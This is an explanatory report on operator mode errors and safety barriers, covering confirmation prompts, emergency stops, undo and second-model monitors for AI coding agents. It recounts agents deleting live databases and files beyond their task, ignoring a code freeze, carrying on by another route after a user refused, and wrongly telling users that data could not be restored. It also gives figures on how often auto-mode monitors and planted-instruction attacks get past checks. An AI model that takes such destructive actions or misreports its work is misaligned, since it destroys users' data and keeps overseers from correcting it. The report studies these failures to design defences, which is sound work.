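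The September case meets the cruise control test for a trap almost exactly. A folder inside the mirror and a junction to the live project look alike, but deleting everything inside has very different effects in each. It is a less pure example than the July case because the agent wrote a script that did the deleting, and human programmers have made the same error with links for decades. The Replit case fits worst because the agent later acknowledged the freeze, so it may have disregarded an instruction without misjudging the state of the system.

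The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

If agents can make mode errors, the research on pilots and text editors still applies, but some of the warnings it recommends would reach the human operator instead of the agent. Sellen's pink screen was a signal to the person at the controls, as Degani's missing lamp would have been. In July 2026, a red banner telling the developer that his database was live would have changed nothing, because the agent chose the address. The agent would have needed the warning in the text it received, and a refusal from the database would have been better still.

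This suggests treating the agent as an operator too. The developer commands the agent, and the agent commands Prisma. The goal that no single operator action should be enough to cause serious harm then applies both to the person's request and to each command the agent issues, so guarding only what the person types is insufficient. NASA's definition of an operator is almost broad enough to include agents, although it was plainly written with people in mind.

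Agents also make Norman's comparison of expectation with outcome more practical, because an agent can record its expectation. Before any deletion, a program could require the agent to state how many files it expects to remove, then halt the script once it has deleted that many plus a small margin. With 7,332 files in the old mirror and a limit of 8,000, the developer would have lost at most 8,000 live files instead of 48,218. But this works only if the same error doesn't affect the estimate. If the agent had counted the files with a command that also followed the links, it would have predicted about 55,550, and the check would have passed.

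Errors by agents may also be more correlated than errors by people. Two pilots who misunderstand go-around mode usually do so in different ways, after different training. Thousands of customers run copies of the same model, so a tendency to misuse one Prisma option could reappear in all of their projects. A fix in Prisma would also reach many of those projects at once, which is a reason to put the barrier there.

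### Wrong settings in training and release

The operators in these cases were using a finished model. The people who train a model or write its standing instructions are also operators, and one wrong setting can affect everyone who uses the model.

An early example comes from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which trained the language model GPT-2 on people's ratings of its writing. Training pushed the model to increase

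*r* − *βD*,

where *r* is the predicted rating, *D* measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and *β* sets how much that matters. Without the penalty *βD*, a model may find meaningless text that happens to earn a high score.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers remark that this would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. In effect it was pursuing

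−*r* − *βD*,

which is fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep, and found out when the training had finished.

This was a slip in Norman's sense, and it trained the model to produce what a careful safety instruction was meant to prevent. The harm was negligible because the model was an unreleased experiment. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production, so that a rater who noticed the change could have halted the run. An automatic test would have taken less effort. Before training, a program could score one plainly good text and one plainly bad one, and block the run if the bad one scored higher.

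A more public case came in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, not the underlying model. The update, made late on 7 July, had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. Some of these told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and Grok echoed extremist views that users posted.

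If that account is complete, the cause was an old setting that an unrelated change switched back on. There is some reason to doubt that it is complete, because a few days earlier xAI had deliberately added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after the posts appeared. An outsider can't tell how much the setting and the line each contributed. Adding the line would be a mistake of intention, and a better procedure for updating code would not have caught it, because the code would have done what xAI wanted.

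### Catching a bad setting before it reaches everyone

Engineers have two standard barriers against such changes, and both work whether the setting was a slip or a bad idea.

The first is an automatic test that runs whenever a setting changes. For a chatbot, it would send a fixed set of provocative messages to the changed system and block the update if the replies got worse. The test has to run on the same system that users will get. After an unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025, xAI had promised stricter review of changes to them. But a reviewer who reads the instruction file won't see a fault in the code that decides which instructions reach the model. A program can compare the assembled text with the approved version and stop the release if it finds even one unexpected line.

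The same idea suits a coding agent. A script could block a session from starting if the address for the shadow database matches the live one, or if the password in use allows deleting data when the task doesn't require deletion.

The other barrier is staged release, in which a company applies a change to a small share of its users, watches the results and then widens it. If xAI had given its update to 1 per cent of traffic for an hour, the exposure would have been 1,600 times smaller than 16 hours at full scale. The small stage still has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a share *b* of replies is bad and a monitor recognises a share *d* of the bad ones, the chance that it catches at least one in *n* replies is

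1 − (1 − *bd*)ⁿ.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad and the monitor recognises 80 per cent of those. After 500 replies it has a 33 per cent chance of having caught one, and after 5,000 replies a 98 per cent chance. A company that widens the release after the first 500 will usually miss the fault. (These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that bad replies occur independently. A fault that only extremist posts set off would tend to come in clusters.)

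Staged release helps little when one person gives one command to one database, because there is no small group of users to try the command on first. The nearest substitute is a dry run, in which the tool lists what it would delete without deleting anything. A dry run of the September script would have listed 55,550 files to delete for a mirror of 7,332 files.

### Where these cases belong

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest survey of such failures. From 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents as of 17 June 2026, they kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to several. They also coded each incident for autonomy. In low-autonomy cases the user took part in each step, and in high-autonomy cases the agent led and the user delegated, approved or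 watched.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 | Operator buys the eggs |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's freeze |
| The user sees the failure but has no time to stop it | 60 | 54 | PocketOS |
| Old permissions extend to new tasks | 44 | 28 | Kiro |
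| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | An agent from Google erases a whole drive partition |
| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | An agent deletes a folder with about 15 years of family photographs |

These examples come from Wang and colleagues. The categories also fit the later cases, which happened after their data ended. The July reset went beyond what the developer had delegated. The September deletions ran where he couldn't see them and destroyed part of what he needed to reverse them.

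All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends heavily on the agent's configuration, and that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings. They also found that limits users set in advance often failed because they went through the same channel as the instructions, and they give Replit's freeze as an example. This supports enforcing limits through passwords and code, where the agent can't weigh them against the rest of the conversation.

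Wang and colleagues sorted incidents by what people could know, stop and undo, and none of their categories covers an agent's own mode error. They relied on observable evidence instead of inferring the agent's internal state, which was sensible for news reports because these rarely include a full log. But an agent that mistakes a live database for a test one can then end up in the same category as an agent that ignores an order, even though a clear label on the database might help in the first case and wouldn't in the second.

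### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows. Collected incidents show that a kind of failure is possible and what it looks like, but they can't give a rate. If *k* cases become public, a share *s* of all cases becomes public, and people run *M* sessions with agents, the rate is

*k* / (*sM*).

Only *k* is available. Suppose there were 10 public cases in 10 million sessions. The true rate would be one case per 100,000 sessions if one in ten cases becomes public, but one per 1,000 sessions if only one in a thousand does.

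The number of sessions is large and growing. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents now create 60 per cent of Supabase's new databases. The number of accidents could therefore rise even if the rate per session falls.

Probably only a small share of these incidents becomes public, and that share isn't a fair sample. The developers in both 2026 cases chose to post on Reddit, and an agent that reports its own error makes a better headline than one that corrupts a table without reporting it. A company that loses customer data has reasons to keep quiet. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity agent describes losing an entire Supabase database after asking for help with an administrator's login. The user had only a few active clients, and the loss could easily have gone unrecorded.

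Even the count of public cases is incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, all 2,775 would contain about 228 more incidents, a third as many as they analysed. They warn that their counts describe what people have reported, not how common each failure is in use. Agent makers could estimate that frequency much more closely, since they can count both sessions and destructive commands, but they would still need a way to learn which deletions the user had wanted.

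## Do confirmation prompts catch the mistake?

A confirmation prompt is probably the cheapest barrier to add. Before an agent deletes a database or a robot starts a kick, a box asks the operator whether to go ahead. To stop a bad command, the operator has to read the prompt, understand what the command will really do, and cancel it. If these have chances *r*, *s* and *c*, each given the one before, the share of errors that the prompt catches is

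*d* = *r* × *s* × *c*.

Different errors lower different factors in this product. An operator who presses "kick" instead of "wave" would cancel if they read the prompt, but after confirming a hundred waves they click "yes" from habit, so *r* is low. In a mode error, *s* is low because the question fits the operator's false belief. A developer who believes she is connected to a test database can read "Delete all records?" carefully and still confirm. In a mistake of intention, *c* is low because the operator knows what will happen and wants it.

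### The missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the state of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Fortune (2018) quotes the governor as saying that an employee "pushed the wrong button". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates alerts in the United States, investigated and reached a different conclusion.

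*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the FCC's preliminary findings. A supervisor started an unannounced drill by phoning the warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he heard that line but not the word "exercise". He chose a live alert from a menu that also listed the test alerts, and clicked "yes" when the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

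On this account, the officer committed a mode error. He was sure that a real attack was under way, and a live alert is the right response to one. The prompt would hardly have helped against a slip either, because it had the same wording for tests and live alerts. Adding the word "LIVE" might have stopped an officer who meant to send a test, but this officer meant to send a live alert.

The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so the evidence that he believed the threat was real is his own written statement. Wiley said the FCC could not fully judge the statement's credibility, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered the misleading line. The final report in April was firmer and found that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The story that he pressed the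 wrong button is therefore probably false.

An officer could send the alert without a second person's approval. The agency now requires two officers to sign in and validate every alert and every test. In testimony to a Senate committee, McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because nobody else thought the threat was real. This is convincing here because the other officers had heard the word "exercise". The rule would help less if a recording misled everyone in the room. Because it also covers tests, officers will approve many harmless messages together, and the second approval could also become a habit.

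### How people stop reading

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, sets in quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-scanning study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues recruited people online to review games, and 2,277 of them reached a box that looked like a Windows request for permission to install software. Some saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft" and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain box, 63 per cent of those shown the real name installed the software, as did 61 per cent of those shown the fake one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference.

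In another experiment, the researchers created the habit by having participants dismiss the same box repeatedly, as fast as they could, while it showed a line of text with no useful information. The text then changed to an instruction to choose "no". Only 14 per cent of participants with a plain box followed the instruction the first time.

People racing through a dull paid task are an extreme case. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, reports a more natural test. Over three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The students had to reject any app with one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. They had passed a quiz on the four and knew they could lose course credit for ignoring them. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, yet the share of risky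 apps they rejected fell from 87 to 64 per cent. The decline was slower for students whose warnings changed appearance each time, and a day or more without warnings restored some of the lost attention.

### Approving what an agent does

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that users miss mistakes, because most of the commands were probably harmless. For a better test, Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

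The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative. Real users might catch a good deal more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

Many users stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by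 another route.

Even an attentive person can't catch an error that the prompt leaves out. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. When it asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the request looks fine. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

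| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

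Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain, because the study's adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points but the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 violations under each of the two fullest prompts.

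These volunteers had little time to form a habit, and on average half the requests they saw contained a violation. An operator who sees one violation in a thousand requests would probably do worse.

### Prompts that demand fresh thought

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested designs that make prompts harder to click through. The table gives the share of people who installed the fake publisher's software and the share who immediately noticed the changed instruction after the repetitive task.

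| Design | Installed the fake software | Noticed the change at once |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 61% | 14% |
| An extra pop-up asking people to check the publisher | 55% | Not tested |
| High-contrast text | 39% | 15% |
| A moving highlight and a forced delay | 31% | 59% |
| Retyping the key text | 32% | 73% |

Between 60 and 68 per cent of people installed the genuine software under each of these designs, so the better ones did more than discourage installation. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain after habituation, of two to three times.) The extra pop-up, the closest of these designs to "Are you sure?", helped least. Bright text worked on people who saw it once but not on people who had got used to it. Retyping kept the most attention but took the most time.

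Getting people to read a prompt is not enough to make them cancel. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software, 23 could later pick that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd name and went ahead often said that their antivirus software would protect them. Their mistake was in what they intended to do, so more typing would not correct it.

Whether retyping helps catch a mode error depends on what the operator must type. If the test and live databases are both called "customers", typing that name won't challenge an operator's false belief that they are in the test database, but typing "live" would. A preview can also challenge that belief. A developer who thinks a database is disposable may stop on reading that it holds 22 tables and that a user added a review two minutes ago. The preview has to come from the database itself, not from an agent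 that may have made the same mistake. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues built their summaries from a separate record of the agent's actions.

A forced delay gives the operator time to notice a slip. It suits a command that makes a robot kick, but would be dangerous on a stop command. The delays that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested applied only to the risky choice, and people could always cancel immediately. If the operator can easily undo an action, a confirmation prompt may be unnecessary.

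### How often should a machine ask?

Each extra prompt makes the next one less likely to get attention. In Vance and colleagues' model of the phone experiment, the odds that a student rejected a risky app fell by about 2.7 per cent with every standard warning, a rate that would halve them after about 26 warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has a 90 per cent chance of reading the day's first prompt (odds of 9 to 1) and that the odds halve with every 25 prompts. After *n* prompts the odds are 9 × 2^(−*n*/25).

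| Prompts already seen that day | Chance of reading the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 25 | 82% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 3% |

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 200, is dangerous. If the agent asks about every action, the operator has a 41 per cent chance of reading the prompt for the dangerous one. If it asks about only the five that look most severe, the operator reads about 89 per cent of the prompts, but can catch the dangerous action only if it is among the five. Asking about five is therefore better if the dangerous action has more than about a 46 per cent chance of being one of them.

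Anthropic's testers lost attention at a similar rate, since their odds of refusing fell by a factor of about four from the start of a session to the period after 50 prompts. But their refusal rate started at 17 per cent, not 90. Showing fewer prompts does little if the operator wouldn't have objected even to the first.

One recent experiment also found no benefit from asking less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40 per cent of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that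 went too far, and they approved 46 per cent of the seven.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions when prompted. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, and the design can't show why they approved so much. The session was also too short for much habituation. Some approvals were surely deliberate, because people may want an extra they didn't request, such as a lounge pass. Even so, the results show that the right person can receive a prompt at the right moment and still approve an overreaching action.

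### Letting a second model screen the actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that replaces most prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Actions that only read files pass without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, since the user can inspect those edits later. For everything else, such as shell commands, the second model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning through the case.

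The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, which might contain planted instructions. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

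Anthropic published these rates for the two stages:

| | Quick judgment alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False stops among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false stops but also lets more dangerous actions through. The measured miss rate of 17 per cent is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

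In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5 per cent, so those commands were also harder for people to catch. Having these testers check everything auto mode had passed would have raised the total caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

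An outside test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios involving tasks such as deleting branches or cancelling jobs. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8 per cent of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses occurred because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the second model, but that model also missed 70.3 per cent of the bad actions it did review. People could reasonably disagree about what a vague request permits, and another AI model did much of the labelling. Still, the differences between miss rates of 11, 17 and 81 per cent suggest that the rate depends heavily on which commands a tester chooses.

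OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. The nearest comparable figures come from a test Anthropic commissioned, in which Trajectory Labs attacked both products with planted malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review and in none of 720 against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test. The test measured resistance to attackers, so it doesn't show how often either product misses an honest error or blocks a good command.

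Auto mode mainly guards against an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and it protects less when the instruction itself is wrong. If a developer types "reset the database" in a window still connected to the live system, her message counts as evidence that she wants the reset. The second model isn't given earlier query results, which might show real customers. It may still block the command as destructive, but it can't reliably detect that she has the wrong database in mind. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but few testers in Anthropic's own experiment reviewed carefully enough to refuse a clearly dangerous command.

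## Can a wrong mode be stopped or undone once it is running?

When a bad command gets past every check, the operator can still try to stop the machine or reverse what it has done. For robots, stopping matters far more than reversing, since nobody can reverse an injury. Software agents often work too fast for anyone to stop them, but some of their actions can be reversed.

### Stopping a machine that has to balance

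IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The joints go limp and the robot falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The robot can settle into a stable position first |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | The robot stands still but keeps balancing |

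An emergency stop must cut the machine's power, either immediately (category 0) or after a controlled stop (category 1), because a machine that still has power can start moving again. Category 0 is fine for a conveyor belt, which halts. A standing humanoid would fall if its power were cut, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

A rough calculation of a fall without them treats the robot as a stiff rod 1.3 m tall, about the height of a Unitree G1, leaning by 5 degrees when the power goes off. It reaches the floor in about 1.1 seconds, and its head lands 1.3 m from its feet. A real robot's knees would probably fold, so it would land sooner and closer. Even so, the imaginary dancing robot described earlier needed only 1.1 m of clear floor, so a table could be far enough away for the dance but close enough for the robot to hit when it falls.

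Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid for warehouses and factories, therefore has a category 1 stop. When someone presses its emergency switch, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Pressing the switch starts one more movement, and people nearby should stay clear until it ends. Ding and colleagues found a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the G1, which is long enough for another full arm swing.

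### A stop control that survives the fault

Staff at the Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino seem to have had trouble finding any stop control for the robot. In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran describes footage of several employees wrestling the robot back while another appears to use a phone, as if trying to stop it through an app. Boran doesn't know whether the robot had an emergency stop, but if it did, nobody in the video reached it quickly. If unlocking a phone and finding the right screen takes ten seconds, a robot that swings its arms once a second will swing them ten more times.

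A humanoid robot in the Chinese city of Shaoxing reportedly kicked the remote out of its operator's hand during a routine test on 7 September, leaving him with no control over it. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says he dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers, whom the article does not name, suspected a feedback fault in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. The evidence is thin, since the article consists of one paragraph and a social media video posted on 7 September, and the test may have taken place earlier. If the account is right, the cause was a malfunction rather than an operator's mistake, but an operator who had started the wrong routine would have lost the remote in the same way.

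The means of stopping a robot must not depend on the part that has gone wrong, or on anything that part can reach.

| What the stop depends on | When it fails | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-held remote | The robot knocks it away | The robot stops when the signal ends |
| An app on one employee's phone | The phone is locked or its owner is on a break | A dedicated button that any employee can press |
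| A button on the robot's body | The arms are swinging in front of it | A second button on the wall |
| The program that runs the routine | The program hangs | A separate controller that can cut the power |
| The balance sensors | Their readings are wrong | A time limit, after which the power goes off anyway |

For a robot to stop when it loses the signal, its remote has to transmit continuously, but only while somebody grips it. The robot then also stops if a kick knocks the remote out of the operator's hand. The designer has to choose how long the robot waits before it treats silence as a lost signal. Suppose the remote sends ten messages a second and the radio link loses 1 per cent of them at random. A robot that stops after two missing messages in a row will stop needlessly about 3.6 times an hour. If it waits for three, that falls to about once in 28 hours, and the robot reacts only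 a tenth of a second later. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so needless stops would be more frequent than this. Staff who tire of them may tape down the grip.

Agility puts Digit's safety functions on a separate controller. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the controller's rating as performance level d, which in the relevant ISO standard means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The emergency stop signal travels over a dedicated safety protocol, which an Agility press release on Business Wire also describes. In such protocols, the receiving device treats a late or corrupted message as a fault and enters its safe state. The rating covers equipment failures, not whether an employee can reach the button in time.

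A category 1 stop also has a weakness, because the robot needs working balance sensors to settle safely. If the Shaoxing developers were right about the sensor or the feedback, a controlled stop might have failed too. This is why the table sets a time limit. If the robot hasn't come to rest within, say, two seconds, the safety controller cuts the power, even if the robot falls. In a laboratory, engineers can hang the robot from an overhead harness so that even an immediate power cut does little harm.

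### Sitting down as a safe state

A robot that is already sitting or kneeling has little distance to fall, so it can lose power without endangering the people around it. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, uses this principle. It launched in September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The robot watches continuously for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

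Unlike an emergency button, this stop protects against operator error even if nobody notices the error. If the operator starts a vigorous routine with a child nearby, the robot sits down regardless of the command. However, the robot still has to detect the child, and the stop responds only to people. At Haidilao, it would not have protected the crockery unless the diners behind the crockery had triggered it.

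The robot can sit down in time only if it detects a person from far enough away. Suppose it needs 0.1 seconds to detect someone and 2 seconds to reach the floor. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 3.4 m in that time, so the robot must detect them from at least that distance to be seated when they arrive. Someone who comes round a corner 1.5 m away reaches the robot in less than a second, before it is seated. At that range, freezing the arms might be the better response. The detection and sitting times here are invented, and a buyer would need Agility's measured ones, preferably with a load. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and if it is holding a heavy crate when it has to sit down, it also needs somewhere to put the crate.

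A robot can also shut down in part. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's robots, describes a robot that first has to recognise that it is facing a human and not a stone pillar, and then power off parts of itself. For a dancing robot, the natural choice would be to cut power to the arms but not the legs. The controller would then have to keep the robot balanced with two limp arms, which engineers can test in advance.

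### What software can take back

Software has several ways of reversing an action, and they fail in different circumstances.

**Undo** records each change with enough information to reverse it, and works as long as that record survives. In an experimental text editor that Norman described, one mode error destroyed both the manuscript and the means of undoing the damage.

**Delayed deletion** hides an item at once but erases it only after a waiting period, as a computer's recycle bin does. According to an account in the journal *Nature*, relayed by Gizmodo, a professor named Bucher lost two years of academic work when he temporarily switched off ChatGPT's "data consent" option to see whether he would keep all its functions. All of his chats disappeared permanently and his project folders were empty. A 30-day delay would have saved the work, but OpenAI would then have kept data for a month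 after the user had apparently withdrawn consent, and some users would reasonably object to that. A company can meet both needs by hiding the data immediately, using it for nothing, and offering "erase now" as a separate action.

A **snapshot** is a copy of a whole system at one moment. If a company takes one every midnight and an agent wipes the database at 6 p.m., the company loses 18 hours of work. Old snapshots also get deleted, so a company that keeps seven nightly copies and discovers the damage after ten days will find it in all seven.

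**Transactions** group several changes so that a database applies either all of them or none. The program can cancel all the changes until it commits the transaction. An agent could delete records inside a transaction, compare the number deleted with the number it expected, and commit only if they match. A transaction can't undo changes after the commit. It also protects only what is inside the database, so it can't help if an agent deletes the disk that stores the database.

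None of these methods reaches beyond the system that uses it.

| Action | Remedy afterwards | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | A correction | People have read the original and may have acted on it |
| Paying money | A refund | The recipient may refuse |
| Disclosing a password | A new password | Whatever someone did with the old one |
| Disclosing a medical record | A request to delete it | The recipient still knows what it contained |

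A short delay before such an action leaves the system can help. For example, an email program that holds each message for a minute gives the sender time to cancel it. But a delay also slows correct commands. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert. Holding every alert for that long would have prevented the scare, but would also make the system useless in a real attack.

### Two deletions and two recoveries

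In April 2026 a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The founder, Jer Crane, had given it a routine task. When he asked for an explanation, it replied that it had deleted the storage volume "to 'fix' the credential mismatch" and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. As in the Replit case, that explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission, but it had a token that allowed them.

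The backups apparently didn't help at first. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) mentions reports that the agent deleted them along with the live data. Crane said that three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that the newest copy he could reach was about three months old. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and its customers temporarily lost access to their bookings. The company recovered its data two days after the deletion. Mallett doesn't explain where the recovered data came from, but Crane evidently didn't expect to get it back, since he had described it as lost.

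William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had a milder experience in November 2026, when he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, Claude accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn syllabus and notes from a 2023 class. The message he found on his return, reproduced in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), said that they could not be restored. On X, Baude described the loss as "a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus".

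The message was wrong about the files, which were recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Replit's agent had made the same error when it told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Even if an agent is right that it can't restore something with the tools it has, its operator should look for other ways to recover it before giving up.

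Baude's notes were saved by Dropbox's history of earlier versions, which Cross says Claude could not reach. A second copy alone would probably not have been enough, because Dropbox keeps a folder identical across devices, and a file that a program deletes on a laptop normally disappears from the others too. Whether an agent can reach the version history depends on its permissions. An agent that also controlled a browser logged in to Dropbox might have been able to delete the history.

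PocketOS and Baude both had backups, but only Baude's were outside the agent's permissions. When the same token can delete the database and its backups, the share of failures that defeat both barriers (*c* in the earlier calculation) is close to one for this kind of error, however many backups there are. The developer who lost 48,218 files in September had a similar problem because his project's history was on the same disk. Antipov recounts that afterwards Git, the program that kept the history, could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

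### How long does a person have?

Someone who means to stop a wrong mode by hand has to notice it, reach the control and wait for the machine to stop. They succeed only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(reach) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm).

The cases so far give some idea of the times involved.

| Case | How long the harm took | When somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceShipTwo | Under 4 seconds from the word "unlocking" | The pilot did not know that the locks were open |
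| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Afterwards |
| Nagoya | 100 seconds | Within about 5 seconds, but the crew could not leave the mode |
| The deleted project | 103 seconds | After the script had finished |
| Baude's notes | Some time during lunch | On his return |

The crew at Nagoya noticed in time but failed for another reason. In the other cases a better stop button would have changed little, because nobody was in a position to press it. With software agents the time to notice is usually the longest of the three, because people use agents so that they can do something else while the agents work.

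Even an attentive person may be too slow to prevent damage. The September script deleted about 540 files a second. If the developer had noticed after ten seconds and stopped the script five seconds later, it would still have deleted about 8,000 files. PocketOS's agent deleted a whole storage volume, and stopping the agent would not have restored any of it.

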